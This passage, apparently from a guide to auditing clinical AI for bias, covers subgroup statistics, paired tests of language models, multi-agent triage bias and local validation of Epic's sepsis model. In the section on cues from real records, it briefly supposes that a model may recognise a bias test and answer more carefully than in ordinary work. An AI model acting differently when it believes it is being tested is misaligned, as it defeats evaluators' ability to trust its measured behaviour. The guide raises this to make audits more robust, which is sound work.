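A hospital that sees 5,000 patients a year would need eight years to reach 40,000. It can instead look for true cases directly, since healthy patients don't affect sensitivity. A disease register or pathology archive might supply 200 confirmed cases from the smaller group. These should include the same mix of mild and severe illness as the hospital sees, or the result will be misleading. The tester cannot calculate positive predictive value directly from such a sample, because it contains too many ill people. Several hospitals could also run the same test and publish their results separately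 and combined.

If there are still too few cases, the tester should report how uncertain the result is. Suppose the model finds 24 of 30 ill patients in group B. Its sensitivity is 80%, with a confidence interval from about 63% to 90%. The model is very unlikely to be failing completely on group B, but it could still be much less sensitive for that group than for others. Until the hospital has collected more cases, it could have a doctor read every scan from group B without relying on the model.

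### Testing many groups at once

Each extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real gaps exist, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. Comparing 40 groups on three measures takes 120 comparisons, which would produce about six false alarms on average.

The gap between the best and worst groups is especially misleading because picking the extremes almost always gives a number above zero. For the Boston data, Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance alone would typically produce an AUC gap of 0.046 between the best and worst racial groups. They observed a median gap of 0.060.

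The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each has to be significant at the 0.5% level, which raises the number of true cases needed per group from about 200 to about 330. Lotfinia and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps testers report as significant.

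A strict correction makes real gaps easier to miss, and a missed gap may do more harm than a false alarm. One compromise is to apply the correction only to the few comparisons named in advance and to check any other large gap on new patients.

Published results need the same caution. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares groups on 48 findings in Spanish chest X-rays. For "multiple nodules", which appeared in 102 images, it reports a gap of 24.1 points between women and men, with a confidence interval from 22.5 to 26.0. That interval is far too narrow for so few images. Even if the cases were split evenly between the sexes, the uncertainty would be roughly 15 points either way.

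### Checking calibration and the threshold

If the model predicts risks, the tester can add up the predicted risks in each group and compare the total with the number of people who had the outcome. Suppose the predictions for 800 patients in group B add up to 96 cases, but 132 occur. The ratio of actual to predicted cases is 1.38, with an interval from about 1.14 to 1.61, so the model underestimates this group's risk. Totals can match even when predictions are too high for some patients and too low for others, so the tester should repeat the comparison within bands of predicted risk.

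When error rates differ between groups, the cause may be the threshold or the model's ranking of patients. A lower AUC in group B means the model is worse at distinguishing ill from healthy people in that group, and changing the threshold will not fix that. If AUC is similar but group B's scores are lower overall, a shared threshold will miss more of its ill members and wrongly flag fewer of its healthy ones. Calculating both error rates at several thresholds shows how changing the threshold would affect them.

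Separate thresholds for each group can equalise one error rate, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out several drawbacks. The hospital has to know each patient's group, a threshold estimated from a small group is unreliable, and the number of thresholds grows quickly with combinations of characteristics. Using race to set them may also be unlawful in some countries. Setting thresholds by a technical factor instead can sometimes reduce the difference in error rates between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter in which separate thresholds for different X-ray views reduced a racial gap in missed disease.

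### Why the measures conflict

If a condition is more common in one group than in another, no imperfect model can equalise every measure. The false positive rate (FPR) depends on the prevalence p, the positive predictive value (PPV) and the sensitivity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

The formula follows from counting people. True positives make up p × sensitivity of the whole group, and each comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing by 1 − p, the healthy share of the group, gives the false positive rate. Take two groups with the same sensitivity and positive predictive value:

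| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Ill | 600 (20%) | 300 (10%) |
| Ill and flagged | 480 | 240 |
| Healthy and flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 320/2,400 = 13% | 160/2,700 = 6% |

The model wrongly flags healthy members of group A more than twice as often as healthy members of group B. If the developer raised group B's false positive rate to 13% and kept its sensitivity at 80%, the positive predictive value for group B would fall to 40%. In the similar dispute over COMPAS, each side cited a different measure.

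Which measure matters most therefore depends on how the system is used. Sensitivity matters most when a missed case delays treatment, and the false positive rate when a wrong flag leads to a fraud investigation. Positive predictive value matters most when every flag leads to a risky procedure, such as a biopsy, because it shows what share of those procedures were justified. A programme that gives a fixed number of places to the people with the highest scores needs scores that are calibrated for need in every group.

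### The chest X-ray underdiagnosis study

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues applied this kind of test to 707,626 chest X-rays. They trained a standard image network on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert (a collection from Stanford), on the NIH's ChestX-ray14, and on all three combined. They split each collection at random, with no patient in both the training and test data. The MIMIC-CXR split had 298,137 training images and 36,421 test images. The models' AUC, averaged over all labels, ranged from 0.81 to 0.86. They applied one threshold to all groups.

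The study's main measure was the share of ill patients for whom a model predicted "no finding". The researchers call this a false positive rate because the model wrongly predicts the "no finding" label. When the task is detecting disease, the same figure is the miss rate, or 100% minus sensitivity.

In MIMIC-CXR, the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Their miss rates were often even higher for people in two of these groups. For example, they missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. In CheXpert and the combined data, miss rates were also highest for women and younger patients.

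In the NIH data, by contrast, the rates were highest in men and in patients over 80. The researchers suggest that small numbers may partly explain this, since the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80. The NIH hospital also admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer healthy people wrongly labelled as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models selectively underdiagnosed these groups, because random errors would have raised both rates.

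Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the test data could not support this conclusion. When a dataset is split at random, the training and test data have the same faults. Suppose doctors overlooked disease in 20 of 100 ill women. The labels, which a program extracted from the doctors' reports, would record those 20 women as "no finding". A model that copied the doctors would get a perfect score, while one that recognised disease in all 100 women would appear to make 20 errors. Comparing error rates between groups might therefore miss a real bias or suggest one that doesn't exist.

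Bernhardt and colleagues offered another explanation for the high rates in young patients, which is that "no finding" is more common among them. In CheXpert, the label applied to 7% of White women and 9% of Asian and Black women over 40. Among women under 40, it applied to 15% of White, 14% of Asian and 21% of Black women. A shared threshold will produce different error rates in groups that differ this much, and a developer can correct for that by adjusting thresholds or reweighting the data. If the labels are biased, someone has to relabel the images. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, similarly argued that researchers must rule out other differences between patients before attributing a gap to group membership.

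The critics are right that the study could not identify the cause, and its authors had warned that the labels might contain doctors' bias. But the gap could still harm patients. If the labels were mostly correct, the models missed more disease in these groups, whatever the reason. If doctors had overlooked disease in the same groups, the true gap was probably larger, because the test could not count ill patients whom both the doctors and the models missed.

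Later evidence makes it less likely that poor labels explain the whole gap. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists' disagreement over X-rays was low and similar across groups, although radiologists who agree can still overlook the same disease. Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, using 666 CheXpert images that radiologists had labelled directly. The model was about as accurate as three other radiologists on the findings compared, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. If these images have the same racial mix as the full collection, only about 36 show Black patients, so the size of the racial gap is very uncertain.

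### Results with current models

Lotfinia and colleagues built their 117 chest X-ray models from nine existing encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. For each encoder, they trained a simple classifier for each of 13 findings. They set each threshold so that the model found 80% of cases in a separate set of images, and used it for all groups. Within each hospital, they then tested the gap between the best and worst racial groups:

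| Models with a significant racial gap in: | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| False positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |

A false positive here is an X-ray that the model flags even though it doesn't show the finding. Groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed disease. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the models typically flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays without the finding and 28% of White patients'. When the finding was present, they detected it in 50% of Hispanic patients' X-rays and 70% of White patients'. A shared threshold that was too high for one group's scores would produce this pattern, so the results support Bernhardt and colleagues' point about thresholds.

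The zeros for sensitivity and AUC are weaker evidence. X-rays with a given finding are usually much rarer than X-rays without it, so the test could detect smaller gaps in false positive rates than in sensitivity. An AUC gap in MIMIC-CXR typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before correcting for the number of models. The researchers recommend examining the threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing it would remove the gaps.

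Balancing the encoders' training data by race did not narrow the gap in false positive rates. The median gap was 9.6 points with balanced data, 8.9 with the natural mix, and 9.3 with an untrained encoder whose weights were random. A supplier's promise of balanced pretraining is therefore no substitute for testing. Balancing all the training data might still help, since the final classifiers in this experiment learned from unbalanced data.

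Higher overall accuracy does not guarantee smaller gaps between groups either. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of adapting an encoder called Rad-DINO. They resampled the test images to represent demographic groups equally while keeping disease rates unchanged. The most accurate method raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.79 to 0.86. Its racial gaps were larger than the simplest method's for pneumonia but smaller for lung lesions. How strongly a version of the model encoded race did not predict the size of its gaps.

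### Recording the result

The record should name the model version, the threshold, the sites and dates of the test data, and how the tester determined each person's group. It should list every comparison the tester made, including those that found nothing. Heming and colleagues recommend putting such results in the model card, along with results by device and department. With a limit of five points, part of the record might look like this:

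| Group | True cases found | Sensitivity | Gap from first group (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40–74 | 810 of 900 | 90% | – | Comparison group |
| Men aged 75 and over | 534 of 600 | 89% | 1 point (−2 to 4) | Pass |
| Women aged 75 and over | 150 of 200 | 75% | 15 points (9 to 21) | Fail |
| Aged under 40 | 24 of 30 | 80% | 10 points (−4 to 24) | Inconclusive |

The hospital should not use this model on women aged 75 and over until someone has found and corrected the cause. Nobody knows how well the model works for patients under 40, so the hospital needs more cases from that group. A supplier who left out the last row because the numbers were small would hide this uncertainty.

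## Testing language models by changing who the person is

An image classifier does one task, so a tester can count its errors in each group. A hospital may use one language model both to triage emergency patients and to draft replies to patient messages, and no single label covers both tasks. The model's outputs are text, which someone has to score before anyone can count errors. A deployer also can't realistically audit the training data, because there is too much of it and developers disclose little about it.

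Unlike with an X-ray, a tester can change "man" to "woman" in a written case and leave every symptom as it was. A paired test, also known as a counterfactual audit, compares a model's answers to two such versions. It can reveal a difference even when nobody knows the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) traces the method to a 2004 study in which researchers sent employers otherwise identical résumés. Those with White-sounding names got more replies than those with Black-sounding names.

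### Running a paired test

1. Collect cases that resemble the system's real work.
2. Write versions of each case that differ in one trait, such as race, sex, income or housing, and one version that doesn't mention the trait.
3. Run every version many times, each time in a new conversation, with the instructions and settings that staff will use.
4. Score the answers without knowing which version produced them.
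5. Subtract one version's score from the other's within each case, then average these differences over all cases.

The cases must require the model to make a judgement. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. A copied number cannot show bias, so they replaced the rating with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

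Answers are easiest to score when the model fills in fixed fields, such as an urgency level or whether to order a scan. But short answers may hide a bias that would appear in longer ones, so a system that will write prose for staff should also write prose in the test.

Young and Matthews ran Google's Gemma 3 in a compressed form on their own computer and also through a commercial service. The commercial version recommended the higher opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. A supplier's results for a model may therefore not apply to the copy of it that a hospital runs.

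### Separating a real difference from random variation

A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. *Instability Floors* (2026) measured how often clinical models changed their action when nothing in the case had changed. The rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across models.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model treats homeless patients as less urgent. The tester runs each of eight cases in three batches of 10. The patient has a home in two of the batches and is homeless in the third. The table shows how many times the model classified the case as urgent in each batch.

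| Case | Has a home, first batch | Has a home, second batch | No home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 46 | 34 |

Repeating the same text changed four cases by one answer each, two up and two down. Describing the patient as homeless changed six cases compared with the first batch, all downwards, by a total of 12 answers out of 80, or 15 percentage points. If housing made no difference, each of those six changes would be as likely to go up as down, and the probability of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

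More runs make the figure for each case more precise, but they do not add cases. The smallest average difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × (standard deviation of the differences between cases) / √(number of cases)

In the example the standard deviation is 12 percentage points. Detecting a gap of five points would take about 45 cases, and a gap of two points about 280. Testing many traits and many questions also produces false alarms, just as testing many subgroups of patients does.

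The direction of the changes in a model's answers between versions is more informative than their frequency, which can be mostly noise. If a model labels a case urgent 60% of the time, two runs of identical text will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 cases from the records of a Boston emergency department, added invented first names, and swapped each patient's sex and name to make a second version. Five models rated urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the two versions differently in 12.0% of pairs. When the researchers removed name, age and sex from both versions, which should have made the two texts identical, the model still rated them differently in 11.9% of pairs.

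Nearly all of that 12% could therefore be noise. But the changes went mostly against the woman. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated her as less urgent than the man 2.15 times as often as the reverse, and this ratio fell to 1.00 when the identifying details were removed. Among patients with chest pain, 91 changes went against the woman and 10 against the man. Another model, Nemotron-3-Super, changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, but almost equally in both directions. The researchers treated any rate above 5% as evidence of sensitivity to gender, which is too low a threshold for models this unstable.

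### Results from GPT-4 to models of 2026

In an early landmark study from 2024, Travis Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old. According to Young and Matthews, the model produced stereotyped patient descriptions and misrepresented how often conditions occur in different groups.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the best-known paired test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times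 as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. The patterns appeared in all nine models.

In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over the older GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

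Young and Matthews found less evidence of bias in a pain study they ran in November 2026. They tested 17 models, some with several settings, including Beam, which Reflection AI had released the month before. The models assessed 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician, and six of the researchers' own. Each case appeared with eight combinations of race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

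On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less precise and could not rule out gaps of up to 16 percentage points in how often a model offered one. Answers varied far more between models than between patients. One model recommended the higher dose for the White man in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. The panel's models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were small and had since been replaced by their developers, so the findings may not apply to those companies' current products.

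The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, while some of the largest gaps in the Omar study involved income and LGBTQIA+ labels. Young and Matthews also describe a 2026 triage study that compared models' priorities with patients' later outcomes. Homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. A tester who varies only race and sex could therefore miss the worst problems.

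Other countries and combinations of traits need their own tests. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* examined three Chinese models and found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found gaps in emergency triage by language models for particular combinations of sex and race.

### Twenty teams of models

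Some clinical systems now have several copies of a language model, called agents, discuss a case before giving one answer. Developers hope the agents will correct one another's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also removes bias.

The study combined five models with four discussion arrangements to make 20 teams. In each team, five agents running the same model first rated each case alone. They then revised their answers over two rounds. Depending on the arrangement, they did so after reading the answers of all the others, their two neighbours in a ring, the previous agent in a chain, or a central agent. A last step produced the decision from the five final answers. The 120 cases came from the same Boston emergency department as in *EQUITRIAGE*. The versions of each case differed by one word, so "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old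 Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Each team handled each version three times.

Each of the 20 teams rated the Black version as more urgent on average. Across roughly 7,200 pairs of decisions, the Black version got the more urgent rating in 438 and the White version in 121. Both versions got the same rating in the other 92%. The table shows how many levels more urgent the Black version was rated on average.

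| Model | Agents answering alone | Team decision | Team decision when told to set stereotypes aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| MedGemma | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Llama | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.076 |

Averaged over all 20 teams, the gap was 0.044 levels both before and after discussion. The bias remained because the agents shared it and so did not correct one another.

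Wang and colleagues also argue that every model has at least one arrangement that amplifies its bias, but their evidence is weak. One of their examples is a rise from 0.044 to 0.047, or one level in one of 360 pairs. They report no significance tests. All the teams saw the same 120 cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 separate experiments would be. The gap is also small compared with the models' ordinary errors, which averaged 0.7 to 1.0 levels.

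The usual checks would not have found these differences. The models' average error was almost the same for Black and White versions. When the researchers had two of the models explain their decisions, none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race. Someone reading one patient's record would see a reasonable rating and explanation.

Several remedies failed. Telling the last step to ignore demographics, or hiding race from it, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels, because the agents' ratings already reflected the patient's race. Warning every agent about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. Removing race from the text that every agent reads necessarily closed the gap, since the two versions were then identical, and left accuracy almost unchanged.

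Wang and colleagues prefer to give each agent a different version of the patient, so that the agents compare the versions among themselves. When every agent read all the others' answers, this shrank the gap between the agent that saw a Black patient and the agent that saw a White one by 67% to 94%. But agents that read one another's answers tend to converge anyway. The last step also used a version without race, so the system made only one decision per case and there was no second decision to compare it with. Where race has no bearing on the decision, leaving race out from the start is simpler.

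The study often gives more reason to distrust fixes than to distrust tests of single models. Each model leaned the same way alone as in a team, so a paired test of the model on its own would have given warning of the team's bias. One possible exception is a gap in imaging between men and women that appeared while Qwen3 agents discussed cases through a central agent, but it rested on ten cases and was gone by the final decision. A deployer that buys a team should still run the paired test on the whole system, because the size of the gap depended on how the agents were arranged.

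### When a difference is medically justified

A model should sometimes answer differently when the person's identity changes. Abdominal pain could mean pregnancy in a young woman but not in a man. A hospital may have good reason to admit a homeless patient with an infection that others could treat at home.

One solution is to use only cases in which the trait makes no medical difference. *FairMedQA* (2025) did this with 4,806 pairs based on US medical licensing questions. The questions have known answers, so a tester can also see which version the model got wrong. *EQUITRIAGE* left 22 cases out of its comparison because they involved conditions such as pregnancy or prostate disease.

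Leaving out every disputed case would remove some of the most important ones, including most questions about housing. For disputed cases, two or more clinicians can write down the acceptable answers for each version before anyone runs the model. A range is usually more realistic than a single answer, and *Instability Floors* uses one to separate defensible choices from wrong ones. Testers should still compare versions within the range, because a model that always gives one group the earliest acceptable appointment and another group the latest shows an indefensible pattern even if each answer is defensible.

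Past decisions are a poor substitute for reference answers. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) notes that in observational studies, staff gave Black and Hispanic patients less urgent ratings than White patients with the same complaints, though differences in access to care make the cause uncertain. Accepted medical reasons for treating groups differently can also be wrong. *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a standard formula that multiplied estimated kidney function by 1.212 for Black patients, which made their disease look milder and delayed referral. In 2021, specialists recommended a formula without race. Clinicians who call a difference justified should therefore write down why.

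A difference that gives a disadvantaged group more care is harder to judge. Faster triage for Black patients might offset slower treatment elsewhere. Wang and colleagues object that emergency departments have limited capacity, that unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks, and that care should depend on what a patient needs. Their objection is sound for a system that ranks patients against one another. A hospital that wants to correct a known disparity can do so openly, with a rule it can check, instead of relying on a tendency in the model that nobody chose.

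### Using cues from real records

Few clinical notes open with an explicit label such as "a 38-year-old Black woman". More often, the cue to a patient's group is a name, an address, a request for an interpreter or a remark about insurance, and a model may react differently to these than to an explicit label. Young and Matthews cite an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) examined such indirect cues, which can affect triage even after explicit labels are removed.

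The choice of names can affect the result. In the pain study, Gemma 3 appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men. Most of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, which had an average rating of 7.67. The other, Todd Walsh, averaged 7.77, within the range of the remaining names. The researchers did not test this difference formally, but if Greg Baker had been the only White male name, they might have reported a bias against White men. A test should therefore use several names per group.

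The deployer's records are the best source of cues. Staff can read a sample of notes about patients from each group, list the phrases that reveal which group a patient belongs to, and insert those phrases into the test cases. A clinician has to check each phrase, because one such as "frequent visitor" may also carry medical information.

Realistic cues also reduce the risk that a model may recognise a test and answer more carefully than usual. A short case that starts with the patient's race looks like a bias test. Young and Matthews found a slight tendency to rate Black patients' pain higher than White patients' in 15 of 17 model configurations when the case stated race, and in 12 of 17 when only a name suggested race. They suspect that training has taught models to be careful around explicit labels, but did not test this. Until someone does, a finding of no bias based on explicit labels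 alone deserves less confidence than one based on full-length notes that look like ordinary work.

### What a paired test cannot show

A paired test can identify which words change an answer but not why they do. In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned against women when only the patient's sex was changed, but not when only the name was changed. That narrows down the trigger, but the cause could still be the internet text used in training, the ratings that people gave to sample answers in later training, or the deployer's own instructions. In Wang and colleagues' study, the models leaned towards Black patients, which is the opposite of the pattern observational studies report for human triage, so the models were probably not just copying hospital records. Choosing between the remaining explanations would require access to the training data or experiments on training itself.

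A model's answers can also be equal across groups and still be wrong. When Young and Matthews prompted Gemini-3-Flash to reason step by step, it put 93% of patients in the most urgent category. Its lean against women disappeared, but so did nearly all agreement with the nurses' ratings. Every paired test should therefore report how often the answers were right as well as how much they differed.

The same limitation hides poor service to people who write differently. If all the test cases are in standard English, changing the patient's race doesn't test how the model handles a message in a regional dialect, in Portuguese, or in a recent learner's English. The model might misread "my sugar is up" in every such message, whoever sent it. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) examined how this kind of non-clinical variation in text affects medical answers.

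To test for it, the tester should have people who speak the dialect or language rewrite the same complaints in their own words, and have a clinician who understands both versions confirm that the symptoms match. The tester then scores each version against the same reference answer. Machine translation is a weak substitute because it tends to produce the tidy sentences the model already handles well.

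## What to test before clinical use

No federal rule in the United States requires a hospital to test a clinical AI system on its own patients before using it. The law forbids discrimination through such tools and requires "reasonable efforts" to prevent it, and the FDA reviews some tools before sale. The other steps below are voluntary good practice, but a hospital that skips them is relying on results from other hospitals' patients. Results for one widely used sepsis model show how much those can differ from local ones.

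### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the medical record software used in many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

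Researchers at the University of Michigan checked that figure on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUC of 0.63 in 2021. At the threshold they tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

The two results differed partly because the two sides measured different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis using billing codes, which are imprecise about what happened and when. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its high scores came after a doctor had already suspected an infection. When a later study counted only the scores from before treatment began, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than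 guessing.

Results elsewhere were similar to Michigan's. TechTarget describes a review of outside tests of Epic's tools in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of several hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses were more common.

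Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train further on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. It beat the first version at all of them, and Epic's own figures (an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86) held up much better this time. The results still varied widely:

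| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that finds 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital that trains the second version on its own records can answer questions about who is in them, but it also passes on to the model its own habits, such as ordering too few tests for one group of patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

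### Comparing the training population with local patients

First, without needing access to the model, an analyst compares the supplier's figures with the hospital's own for the past year. The comparison covers age, sex, ethnicity, how common the condition is, which departments the patients were in, and how often important tests are missing.

If the supplier gives results by group, the hospital can also predict the model's overall sensitivity for its own patients. Suppose a model finds 85% of cases in patients under 65 and 70% in older patients. In the supplier's test, 30% of the cases were in older patients, so the overall sensitivity was 80.5%. At a hospital where older patients make up 80% of cases, sensitivity should be about 73%. If a local test gives 60%, the age mix does not explain the gap between 73% and 60%, and the hospital should look for another cause, such as a missing data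 feed.

### Testing on past local records

Next, the hospital runs the model on past patients' records, with the same version and threshold it plans to use in practice. It should exclude any records used in training, including any of its own that it used to adapt the model.

Borrowing a threshold from another hospital is risky. At Emory, a threshold of 37 caught 60% of sepsis cases, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, its staff would have missed far more patients than they expected.

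The test should include patients without a usable score. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second version's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model found there from 60% to 42%. Some of them were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert. But if one group waits longer for blood tests, its patients will be excluded more often, and a comparison of the remaining patients will not show this.

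Results also depend on whether the tester counts patients or individual scores. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, but only 2% of high scores came in the four hours before sepsis began. The typical patient there had 93 scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth. Patients who stay longer have more chances to trigger a false alarm, so if one group has longer stays, the tester should compare false alarms per day as well as per patient.

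The label used for testing needs the same scrutiny as the label used for training. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which counts only patients who received antibiotics and had a sample sent for culture, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counts as not having sepsis. Clinicians can look for such cases by reviewing, in each patient group, a random sample of those who died or went to intensive care without a recorded sepsis diagnosis.

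### Running a silent trial

A test on past records can give the model information it would not have had in live use. For example, a blood result that reached the ward at noon may be recorded under the time the nurse drew the sample, two hours earlier. In a silent trial, the model scores patients as they arrive, using the data available at that point, and the staff treating them do not see the scores.

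Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. They trained the model on about 250,000 of the hospitals' own encounters from 2023, then tested it on 198,494 encounters in 2024. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of encounters and found 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours before onset. Only 11% of the flagged encounters were sepsis cases, and no threshold raised that share above 50%.

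The AUC of the same scores varied with the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The hospital should therefore choose its definition in advance.

Easy cases also raised the overall AUC. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

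The AUC was 0.92 for Black and Hispanic patients and 0.88 for White patients. Sepsis was less common among Black and Hispanic patients, and if more of their visits were for minor problems, easy cases may have raised their AUCs. A hospital should repeat the comparison among admitted patients and count how many cases the model misses in each group at the chosen threshold, which the AUC does not show.

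Testing is less reliable after alerts go live because the alerts can affect which patients are labeled as having sepsis. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues faced this problem because their hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts and could not turn them off. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to the new version, which makes a large distortion less likely.

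The trial should run until each group has the number of true cases the hospital planned for. Before it starts, the hospital should decide whether anyone will look at very high scores as they appear, since a high score may point to a patient the staff have missed.

### Testing how staff use the output

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still help one less. Suppose it finds 80% of sepsis cases in both groups, but nurses act on 90% of correct alerts for group A and 60% for group B. Alerts then lead to treatment for 72% of patients with sepsis in group A and 48% in group B. The gap in response might arise because many group B patients need an interpreter and take longer to assess.

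A pilot on one or two wards can show whether staff respond differently to alerts for different patient groups, if the hospital records the patient's group, what staff did and how long they took for each alert. Staff can also work through written cases with and without the score, which shows whether they follow a wrong score and whether they do so more for some patients than others.

The pilot should also measure how many alerts staff receive. For Epic's second version, Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis starting within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total but did not make each alert more accurate. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them, so the pilot should check whether they ignore alerts more often for some groups of patients than for others.

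### Stopping conditions and sign-off

Before anyone comes to depend on the model, the hospital should write down what would make it switch the model off. The limits below are examples.

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity in a named group falls below the agreed limit | Stops relying on the score for that group and screens those patients another way |
| Alerts rise by half in a week without a matching rise in sepsis | Suspends alerts and checks the data feed |
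| The supplier updates the model, or the laboratory changes a test | Returns the model to silent running |
| Staff report repeated wrong scores for similar patients | Has an analyst and a clinician review the cases within ten days |

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts because Covid-19 had changed who its patients were.

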